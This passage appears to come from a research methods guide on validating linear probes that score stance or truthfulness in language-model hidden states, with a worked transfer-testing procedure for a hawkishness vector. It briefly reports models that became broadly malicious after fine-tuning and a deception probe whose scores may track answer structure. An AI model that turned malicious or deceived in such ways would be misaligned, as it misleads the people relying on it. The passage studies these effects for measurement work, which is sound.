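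The effect was larger in models that had become broadly malicious after other training. Their truth scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. A researcher who switches to a fine-tuned version of a model should therefore test the vector again.

Conversation can change the scores much more than those role-play results suggest. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, built a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones.

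This could mean the direction tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was correct. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and built a new direction. In a conversation where the model gradually came to describe itself as conscious, the new direction still reversed for questions about its consciousness, while scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. Replaying a script written by another model had the same effect. A science-fiction story had much less influence when the prompt presented it plainly as a story.

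The two studies differ in their models, questions and conversations, so it isn't clear why role-play mattered so much more in one of them. When scoring documents, it is safest to give each one a fresh context, without earlier documents or replies. Presenting the text explicitly as a document to assess may also help, as it did with the story, but Lampinen and colleagues did not test this for scoring.

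These experiments separate stance from topic, and a character's beliefs from the model's judgement. They don't test whether a score reflects the writer's own view or the view of someone the writer quotes. A researcher working with newspapers could collect 50 columns that quote a hawkish view and reject it, and 50 that quote one and endorse it. If both groups get similar scores, the vector is measuring the quotations.

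### A transfer test for a new corpus

A high AUROC on a random sample of held-out texts is weak evidence of transfer, because the sample has the same topics and formats as the training texts. A test that changes only the topic can also be too easy. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a deception probe in every transfer between geography, science and history, but it used only 12 facts per subject. It cautions that the probe may have learned the structure of the answers, which could be the same in all three subjects.

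A vector needs a separate test across time periods because the meaning of a concept can change. In the United States, calling for an interest rate of 3 per cent would have been very dovish in 1981 and hawkish in 2015. A researcher who wants to apply a hawkishness vector to a new collection could proceed as follows.

1. **Label texts from the new collection.** Draw several hundred documents that cover its main topics, genres and periods. Have at least two people rate the author's stance without seeing the scores, and record separately whether the text quotes an opposing view.
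2. **Hold out whole groups.** Leave out one topic at a time, then one genre, then one period. Choose the layer, prompt and pooling rule using only the remaining texts. Then try a harder combination, such as recent newspaper columns about housing.
3. **Compare with a local probe.** Train a second probe on part of the left-out group and test both probes on the rest. If the local probe does much better, the hidden states contain the information but the original direction misses it. If both do badly, the labels may be unreliable or the model may not represent the concept well in these texts.
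4. **Compare scores between groups.** Check whether texts with the same human rating get similar scores in each genre and period.
5. **Report the uncertainty.** With 50 hawkish and 50 dovish texts in a group, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.89.

Step 4 catches shifts in scores between sets of texts, which most transfer studies can't detect because they calculate AUROC separately within each set. Suppose a dovish and a hawkish speech score 1 and 3, while a dovish and a hawkish column score 4 and 6. The AUROC is 1 within each genre, but the dovish column scores above the hawkish speech, so the AUROC for all four texts together is 0.75. A researcher comparing the two genres would wrongly conclude that columnists are more hawkish than central bankers. Chat formatting alone shifts truth scores up or down, for example, which is why Sturgeon and colleagues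 avoided comparing raw scores.

If the vector fails on one group, the researcher can add labelled texts from that group and fit one probe to all the texts, or fit a separate probe for each genre. Separate probes may rank the texts within each genre better, but their scores are on different scales. To compare genres, the researcher then needs human ratings on a common scale to align the scores.
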